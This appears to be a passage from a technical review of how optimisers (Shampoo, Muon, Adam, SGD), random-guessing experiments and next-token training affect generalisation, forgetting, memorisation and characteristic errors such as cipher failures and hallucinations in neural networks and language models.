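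The argument implies the direction of both results, less forgetting and a lower effective rank, but not their size. The order of presentation in a position paper is weak evidence that the researchers predicted the results before seeing them, and they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to methods. They tuned the settings separately for each optimiser and stopped training on each scrambled version when its test error was lowest. They conclude from this that Shampoo's advantage came from forgetting less, but that follows only if all three optimisers had learned each new task about equally well. No experiment varied the amount of wasted movement alone, so the proposed mechanism is plausible but untested.

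### Adam and Muon in language models

Muon is closely related to Shampoo. Without its running averages, Shampoo's step becomes the same as Muon's. Both optimisers use the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength (its singular value). For a layer with four weights, the gradient might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

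Gradient descent keeps the two patterns' strengths of 3 and 1. The sign-based rule, our idealised Adam, gives every weight a step of the same size, which keeps the first pattern and deletes the second. Muon sets both strengths to 1, so its step is proportional to the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. In practice, Muon first averages recent gradients and then computes this step approximately.

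Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, list DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon and ask how the equal strengths affect behaviour. In simplified networks they can analyse mathematically, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once. They reason that Muon might therefore miss structure that several tasks share, because it never passes through the simpler solutions.

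They tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the model could count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, although it had never seen −2 in training. When trained with Muon, it did badly on −2. This is a good example of a prediction made in advance, but the model was tiny, and SGD is hard to use for training large language models.

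Their other test shows how easily such a prediction can go wrong. They added a pixel to each MNIST image at a position that gave away the digit, and varied its brightness. Networks trained with SGD were better than those trained with Muon at recognising digits without the pixel if it had been faint in training, and worse if it had been bright. Earlier researchers had argued that SGD's bias towards simple solutions would make networks rely on shortcuts like this. But the update rules were the same at both brightnesses, so a correct prediction also required knowing which pattern was stronger in the data.

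Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, studied memorisation in language models. Since each Muon update changes many patterns at once, they expected Muon to memorise more easily. They trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with its tokens in random order, which a model can learn only by rote. They then gave the models 128 tokens from a training sequence and checked the next one:

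| Optimiser | Correct on normal text | Correct on shuffled text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.14 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.44 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.31 |

The results agree with the hypothesis, but the training losses are far apart. Muon may have memorised more shuffled text partly because it had made more progress overall, though that wouldn't easily explain why it did slightly worse on normal text.

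Comparing networks at equal training loss would help separate the two effects. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons in small controlled tasks. The effect of step size mostly disappeared, but the strength of Adam-style rescaling still affected how updates were divided among the weights.

Easier memorisation can be an advantage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam when a few classes dominate the data, and proved a version of this for a one-layer model. Rare facts are plausibly like shuffled sentences in that a general pattern helps little with either. Researchers haven't agreed on the overall effect, and the title of *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) expresses a much more favourable view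 of Muon.

Liu and colleagues also measured forgetting. They pretrained GPT-2-small, an early, small language model, with either AdamW or Muon, and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions or code. For the same improvement on the new task, models forgot less of their pretraining when they were fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues developed a theory to explain this after observing it. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also reports a mismatch between the two optimisers, and proposes that it arises from their different implicit biases.

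This complicates the claim that some optimisers generally cause less forgetting than others. Pascanu and colleagues started from random weights, so there was no earlier optimiser to match. For a pretrained model, which optimiser causes less forgetting seems to depend on how the model was pretrained.

Their argument about compact representations may not extend to Muon either. Liu and colleagues measured the stable rank of the pretrained weight matrices, which is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's patterns divided by the largest squared strength. It averaged 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW, so the Muon weights were spread over more patterns. The two results do not contradict each other, because stable rank describes the weights and Pascanu and colleagues measured the activity of hidden units. But someone who knew only that Shampoo and Muon both have non-diagonal preconditioners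 could easily have predicted that Muon would have the lower stable rank.

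## Networks found by random guessing instead of gradient descent

SGD, Adam and Muon all follow gradients, so comparing them doesn't show how much of a network's behaviour is due to gradient descent in general. A procedure called guess and check removes gradient descent altogether. A researcher draws all the weights at random, keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly, and repeats this until some networks pass. The researcher then tests those networks on new inputs. If they do better than chance, an optimiser can't be the reason, because guess and check uses the training data only to reject networks.

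In the two-weight classifier from earlier, only the direction of the weights matters, and half of all directions classify the training example (3, 1) as positive. Of the directions that pass this check, about 55% also classify the new input (1, −2) as positive, and about 48% do so for (1, −4). Guess and check is therefore almost equally likely to give either answer on both inputs. The passing directions fill a half circle centred on (3, 1), which is the direction gradient descent finds, so gradient descent gives the majority answer both times. In a larger network, the guessed solutions might agree much more often, and they might also be right.

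### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed that guessed solutions usually are right. Their volume hypothesis concerns weight space, which has one dimension for every weight, so that each point in it is a complete network. Among the points that fit the training data, the hypothesis says, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. For weights drawn at random, this amounts to

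$$P(\text{low error on new inputs} \mid \text{no errors on the training data}) \approx 1$$

If this is true, almost any method that finds a network that fits the training data will find one that generalises well, unless someone designs the method to look for networks that generalise badly. Gradient descent would matter because it is fast, and its implicit bias would have a secondary effect on generalisation.

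*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* was a forerunner of this idea. It reports training an image network with 11 gradient methods and two others, and with every method the network generalised far better than a linear model. Some solutions do fit the training data but generalise badly. In a toy example, Chiang and colleagues fitted 11 training points with a "poisoned" loss that also pushed the network to get five test points wrong, and it got all five wrong. Ordinary training doesn't seem to reach such solutions.

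A single ReLU unit shows why some functions might fill more volume than others. Suppose the unit takes an input *x* between 0 and 1, computes *ux* + *b*, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies the result by *v*. If *u*, *b* and *v* are random numbers between −1 and 1, then in three eighths of draws *ux* + *b* is never positive, so the output is zero for every input, whatever the value of *v*. A function that bends at a particular point and rises at a particular slope needs much more specific weights. If simple functions generally fill more volume and the rule behind the data is simple, most networks that fit the data may compute something close to that rule.

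### Guessing with 16 images

Chiang and colleagues tested guess and check on LeNet, a small convolutional network that had to tell two classes of MNIST digits apart after seeing 16 images. They reported that the guessed networks classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD.

This result depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. Larger weights can lower the loss without changing any answer, so they divided each network's scores by a measure of the size of its weights, and compared guessed and trained networks only if their corrected losses were similar. In slides about the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching. They also tested optimisers that try changes to the weights and keep the helpful ones, with 100 to 1,000 training images. Those methods also work without gradients, but they move through weight space step by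 step, so their success isn't direct evidence about volumes.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem with how Chiang and colleagues had started SGD. The initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such large weights make the network's scores large, so the loss is nearly zero as soon as the network gets the training images right. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops making progress while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training images.

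Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 7, again from 16 images. With the large initial weights, networks trained by SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guessed networks averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The guessed networks' accuracy stayed the same, because rescaling the weights doesn't change a network's answers. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images, which improved accuracy on new images in almost every case.

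SGD therefore has a helpful bias of its own, but random guessing also did surprisingly well. It scored about 33 points above the 50% expected by chance, and properly initialized SGD scored 13.5 points higher still.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using three architectures, pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 32 training images. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD. Width made little difference to how well guessed networks did, or to the chance that a random network would fit the training images. The benefit of extra width must therefore come from SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. Extra depth made guessed networks consistently worse, and SGD networks either got worse or didn't improve. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, since it appears without an optimiser, though they don't claim that depth is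 harmful when there is more data.

### Untrained networks are often simple

Researchers can check without training data whether simple functions dominate weight space. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks, ran each network on a grid of inputs and measured how complex its outputs were. Their measures included the average frequency of the output pattern, which is low for a gentle slope and high for something like television static, and how much a compression algorithm could shorten the list of outputs. Virtually every random network with ReLU units computed a simple function, regardless of its width, its depth or the size of its weights.

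Other architectures behaved differently. When Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with tanh or sine functions, greater depth and larger weights made the outputs much more complicated. Skip connections made the outputs simpler, while multiplying internal signals by one another, as a transformer's attention layers do, made them more complicated. They also built a network whose outputs, when its weights are random, contain all frequencies equally, like white noise. Gradient descent can fit this network to training data, but the trained network is practically useless on new inputs. Guess and check doesn't work with it either. Gradient descent evidently can't make up for an architecture with no tendency towards simple functions.

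That tendency can also be harmful. In one task, the network received several whole numbers and had to classify them by the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. When the correct label alternated quickly as the sum grew, ReLU networks reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved the task, once Teney and colleagues had tuned the scale of the signals inside them. Most ReLU networks that fit the training data will work well on new inputs only if the right answer is simple by the same standard, so anyone applying the volume hypothesis to a new task would have to check that it is.

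The same components influence language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from an untrained GPT-2, with new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Using tanh or sine functions inside the model made them less repetitive, as in the small networks.

### When guessing provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that whether guessing succeeds can depend on the shape of the network. In their task, a model has to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements of it. For example, suppose three of the four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1. If each row is a multiple of the other, the missing entry must also be 1, but without that assumption it could be any number.

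The model in the study is a product of several matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. The depth is the number of matrices, and the width is the size of the inner dimension they share. Guess and check provably gets worse as the width grows, and its performance approaches that of drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. Each entry of a product of wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms, so the entries become nearly independent, and knowing some of them reveals almost nothing about the rest. For normally distributed weights, the advantage over a single random draw shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the width.

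Gradient descent avoids this problem. An earlier theorem shows that, in the two-matrix linear model, gradient descent recovers the hidden matrix at any width, given suitable measurements and small initial weights. So in this model the optimiser is necessary for good generalisation.

Greater depth has the opposite effect. Each multiplication by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound, so a long product comes close to a single pattern. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the failure probability of guess and check falls like 1 divided by the depth. The theorem assumes that the hidden matrix has a single pattern, the kind that deep products tend to produce.

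Their experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. The theorems are compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth made guessing worse, because Peleg and Hein used image classifiers with nonlinear units, on a task that might not have a single-pattern solution. The proof about width doesn't cover ReLU networks, for which Peleg and Hein found that width had little effect on guessing.

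### Estimating volume without guessing

All the image experiments with guess and check used very few examples, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function that labels two classes at random fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. With ten classes and 600 examples, it would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Random networks aren't quite random functions, but the number of tries they need also grows exponentially.

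In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) got around the problem by estimating *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of weight settings that give a network training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting settings. The smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of *g*. It accepts a proposed move to new accuracies *A′* and *Q′* with probability

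$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

If the new combination seems ten times as common as the current one, the algorithm accepts the move one time in ten. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination. After every step it raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes it less likely to stay there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours on several graphics processors.

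The number of settings that fit all the training images fell quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy, so guess and check would almost certainly reach that accuracy. Pakman and colleagues compared it with the results of gradient-based training for three architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The table below shows the smallest network's accuracies on new images. The last column is calculated from them.

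| Images | Number for training | Guessing | Gradient descent | Lead in points | Errors by guessing per gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

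Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks as the training set grows. This is true of the advantage in percentage points, which was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures. But most of the drop came before 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the lead of small-batch training grew slightly in three of the six combinations of architecture and data set.

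The last column makes the conclusion look even weaker. Any lead in percentage points has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On MNIST, guessed networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two architectures, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. So it isn't clear that guessing was catching up on both data sets.

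The evidence for the volume explanation may be stronger with larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes with a related method from molecular dynamics. In many of their models, the most common solution with low training loss did at least as well as a highly tuned SGD network. In one case, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

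### Why more data should help guessing

A random network that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ of getting 1,000 independent training examples right, while a network that is never wrong always gets them right. Each new example therefore rules out a fraction of the bad networks and none of the perfect ones. Guessing works once the remaining bad networks fill less of the parameter space than the perfect ones, so the number of examples needed depends on how much of that space the perfect ones fill.

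Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a lower limit on that volume for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network can explain the data. A large network can contain a copy of it, with very negative biases that keep all the extra units switched off. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value, like *v* in the example above. Madhow and Wang also let the copied weights vary slightly, so that the copies fill a real volume instead of a thin slice. Apart from constants and logarithms, they showed that the error of a random fitting network is at most about

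$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

where the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and *n* is the number of training examples.

For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has at least nine million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can fit the data, the bound is roughly 300,000 divided by *n*, the number of training examples. The bound therefore becomes informative with far fewer examples than the larger network has weights, even though nothing in the procedure favours the simpler explanation. The guarantee also holds when a limited number of labels are wrong.

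The bound weakens as *W* grows, which fits what Alexander and colleagues proved about very wide models. It doesn't compare guessing with gradient descent, which could still do much better. Madhow and Wang describe their random learner as unrealistic and use it to isolate what the architecture contributes.

### The volume of a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume around networks that gradient descent had already found. They moved away from the trained weights in many random directions until the model's predictions had changed by a small fixed amount, then calculated the volume from the distances. Most of these distances are short and a few are much longer, so the method tends to underestimate the volume. To reduce this error, they used Adam's running averages of squared gradients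 to favour directions in which the predictions change slowly.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that randomly drawn weights would produce a model that behaves almost identically to the trained one once in 10^360,000,000 tries. That is like guessing 11 or 12 decimal digits correctly for every weight. This doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, because models that fit the same text but generalise badly could be rarer still.

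Scherlis and Belrose tested that possibility on an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained a second version with a poisoned loss, which encouraged mistakes on a set of held-out images. They predicted that this version would occupy a smaller volume, and by the end of training it did. The result supports the hypothesis only weakly, because it compares the regions around two particular networks. If there are far more bad regions than good ones, the bad ones could still fill more volume in total. Scherlis and Belrose also doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training finds solutions exactly in proportion to their volume.

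### How much is left for the optimiser

Chance accuracy with ten classes is 10%, so the MNIST rows in the table show how much guessing gains over chance and how much gradient descent adds. With 30 images, guessing gains 18.5 points and gradient descent adds 30.2, so about 60% of the total gain depends on the optimiser. With 600 images, guessing gains 65 points and gradient descent adds 13.5, which reduces the optimiser's share to about 17%. These percentages apply only to one small network with binary weights, and the gain from guessing is due to the data as much as to the architecture. Still, they make it hard to believe that gradient descent is the main reason networks generalise once there is a reasonable amount of data. The optimiser matters more when data are scarce and seems to matter more in wide networks, and in very wide matrix models it is indispensable.

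Nobody can run this comparison on a full-sized language model. Pretraining uses vastly more data than any of these experiments, so the optimiser might have little effect on average accuracy, but 600 images are a poor basis for extrapolating to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning often uses few examples, like the experiments where SGD had its largest lead. However, fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and sampling randomly near those weights is very different from sampling randomly from all of weight space.

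Even when random guessing matches gradient descent on accuracy, the choice of optimiser can affect individual outputs, as it did for the volatility models in the previous section.

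## Next-word prediction and the errors it predicts

Pretraining trains a language model to give the actual next token a high probability. Researchers have used this objective to predict particular errors, then looked for them in real models. These errors are fairly good evidence about what is difficult for models, but little evidence about whether models reason. Other people draw a bolder conclusion from the same objective, that a language model only predicts tokens and so doesn't reason.

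### From the objective to expected weaknesses

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method from the study of animals, which is to ask what problem a system developed to solve and derive its likely strengths and weaknesses from the answer. For example, Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. One would expect it to have a better spatial memory than a related bird that depends less on buried seeds, and in experiments it does.

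McCoy and colleagues' approach resembles Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to understand a network through the code that produces it, but requires much less than the code. They use the training task (predicting the next word, or "autoregression"), the training text (the internet) and the fact that neural networks are statistical learners. From these they predict that a model will do better at tasks that are common in internet text than at rare tasks that are equally simple. They also predict that it will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely.

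The prediction about likely answers is surprising, because it is meant to hold even for tasks with exactly one right answer. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the input is an encoded sentence. For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so it doesn't matter how common the correct sentence is. A trained network is rarely that certain. If the first factor is 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is a thousand times as common in ordinary text, then the wrong sentence is about 11 times as probable as the correct one.

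### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. The other 22 shifts are rare. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 news sentences with each shift. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but 2% with a shift of 2 and under 3% with every other shift.

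A person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain these scores. Frequency explains most of the pattern, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the sample of web text the researchers checked.

Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
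|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Use a made-up ending instead of "-ay" | 13% |

Sorting numbers was a useful check. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

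To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers replaced some words in the news sentences with unlikely ones, then shuffled the words to make a third, even less likely set. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a shift of 13 fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words fell from 97% to 53%. The wrong answers could be fluent. For example, GPT-4 decoded a remark about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." As predicted, the probability of the input had a smaller effect, with accuracy at encoding sentences falling from 21% to 11%.

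McCoy and colleagues predicted these effects in advance, though only their direction. They did not change the training algorithm, so their experiments can't isolate the effect of the training objective. The effect of task frequency depends mainly on the data. The same algorithm would presumably produce a model that is good at shifts of 2 if the corpus were full of messages with that shift. Even the effect of likely answers should appear in any imperfect model of the probabilities of internet text, whether or not it learned them one word at a time.

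### Models trained to reason

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving problems through a chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the final answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but like GPT-4 it did better when the answer was more likely.

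The effect of task frequency had nearly disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But a difference may not show in scores so close to perfect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was again clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. With unlikely sentences, it was better at a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also used many more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite the similar scores.

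McCoy and colleagues conclude that one has to consider every kind of optimisation a model went through. That seems right, but it makes the method less informative. They had said beforehand that the reasoning training might remove the effects and that the remaining next-word training might preserve them, so nearly any result would have fitted. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

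Later cipher tests cover newer models, but most were designed to answer other questions. In one condition of *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got 36% of natural text and 20% of random text exactly right with a shift of 12. Asked to undo a shift of 3, it turned "udnler coptzh" into "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct, but the first should have been "rakibo", and GPT-4o wrote a real English word instead. *CipherBank* (2025) classified the mistakes of models including DeepSeek-R1, and found many garbled names in the harder ciphers. If models have trouble with unlikely outputs, they should garble rare names, but counting types of error doesn't test whether that is the cause.

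Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested more recent models on planning problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 new tasks in the style of an international planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best conventional planning program solved 234, while GPT-3.5 had solved none. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with obscure ones, the problems stayed logically identical but the models did worse. McCoy and colleagues would predict this kind of effect, but it has other possible explanations, since meaningful names also carry hints about which actions make sense.

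### Planning from correct prefixes

A popular argument against next-token prediction is that small errors compound. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, an answer of 200 tokens contains an error about 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument assumes the model has learned to predict individual tokens well. They argue that for some tasks it never does, because of how training presents the examples.

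Pretraining uses "teacher forcing", which means that at every position the model receives the correct text so far, even if it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle that exposes a weakness in this method. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a start node, by listing its connections in random order. The model has to write out the path from the start to a given goal at the end of one arm. For example, if the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→8→2 and the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 8, 2.

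When the model predicts the 8, it has already been given the correct 7 and 5, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 5. It can get the final 2 in the same way. The researchers call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements. The shortcut doesn't work for the 5, because two connections begin with 7. To predict the 5, the model has to work backwards from the goal, from 2 to 8 to 5.

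Predicting the other tokens might have taught the model to trace the path backwards, but it learns to predict them with the shortcut first. That leaves only one hard token to learn the search from. Suppose the backward search takes four steps, and training has to find the right operation for each step among ten candidates. Only one of the 10,000 combinations predicts the token, and getting three steps right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

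The researchers trained two kinds of transformer, one of them already pretrained, and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 examples. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training examples. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose an arm at random, so they were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers inserted a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

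Two changes to training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch could learn the task. The other change replaced the correct prefix with meaningless placeholders, which removed the shortcut. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. This is close to a controlled change of the training algorithm, since the graphs and the architecture stayed the same. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained with a newer objective solved close to 100% of such puzzles at every size tested, while ordinary next-token training struggled.

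The failure is real but narrow. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) reproduced it on graphs with only nine nodes, then found several minor changes that let a small transformer learn the task. One was to hide or replace some of the correct tokens during training, a common way of adding noise. Another kept the objective and changed only the prompt, listing each arm's connections in order from the start outwards, still mixed in with those of other arms. Most of these fixes worked less well on larger graphs. Frydenlund calls the original claim about next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", which is a bit harsh, since the model still fails the unmodified task. But if reordering the prompt can remove the failure, next-token prediction can't be the whole cause.

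A later result, which Nagarajan co-authored, is harder to reconcile with the argument. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained each model on one enormous star-shaped graph instead of giving it a new graph in every prompt. The models memorised each connection as a separate fact and were trained to write the paths to some of the endpoints. They were then tested on endpoints whose full paths they had never seen. The shortcut was still available for every token except the hard one, so the 2024 argument implies that the models should fail, but they succeeded even on massive graphs.

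The model had arranged its internal representations of the nodes so that their positions reflected distances in the graph, including distances between nodes that had never appeared together. With this map, finding the right arm takes one comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the usual explanations (the training signal, the architecture and the optimiser) don't straightforwardly account for the map, and they have only a partial explanation based on a simpler model. The same reasoning from the objective therefore predicted failure in both versions of the task, but was right about only one.

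### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive another error from pretraining: plausible false statements, or hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. It assumes that the training text contains no mistakes and that each example asks about one person and gives either the correct date or "I don't know". The key quantity is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 0.2.

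One-off facts matter because they indicate how many facts are missing altogether. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. With a singleton rate of 0.2, roughly a fifth of new questions will concern people who never appeared in training, and for them the model can do no better than guess. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

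$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ measures miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. This omits the theorem's correction terms, which can lower the bound substantially. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

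The training objective affects the bound through δ, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its favoured responses (those with a probability above 1/*E*) and how often those responses occur in real text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If real text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%, this model has a δ of 0.9, and the bound permits its error rate of zero. But such a model has a high pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities of the favoured responses up or down together. As long as δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so pretraining should push δ towards zero.

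This links objective to behaviour more tightly than the cipher experiments do, but the link isn't specific to next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text. The analysis also covers only some errors. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about arithmetic, or about facts that appear more than once in the training data, in an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Invented references to well-known books therefore need another explanation.

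Hallucinations were well known before the theorem, so it explains them after the fact. Its claim that they depend on one-off facts is more specific, and researchers can test it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studies this relationship empirically and notes that good calibration, though normally desirable, could force a model to give some probability to statements that it has never seen and that may be false.

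The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, since later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence partly on how people grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so on those tests even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They suggest penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%.

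### Does a next-token predictor reason?

None of these results justifies the step from "trained to predict the next token" to "only predicts tokens, so doesn't reason". One problem with that step is mathematical. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots) = P(r_1)\,P(r_2 \mid r_1)\,P(r_3 \mid r_1, r_2)\cdots$$

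A sufficiently good next-token predictor could produce any kind of text, including correct proofs of new theorems. It produces one token at a time, as human speakers produce one word at a time, but this restricts only the form of the output, not the computation behind each token.

The blogger Scott Alexander raises a different objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), arguing that the inference confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy with a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the model's weights, but the model doesn't necessarily work by looking up which token usually follows which.

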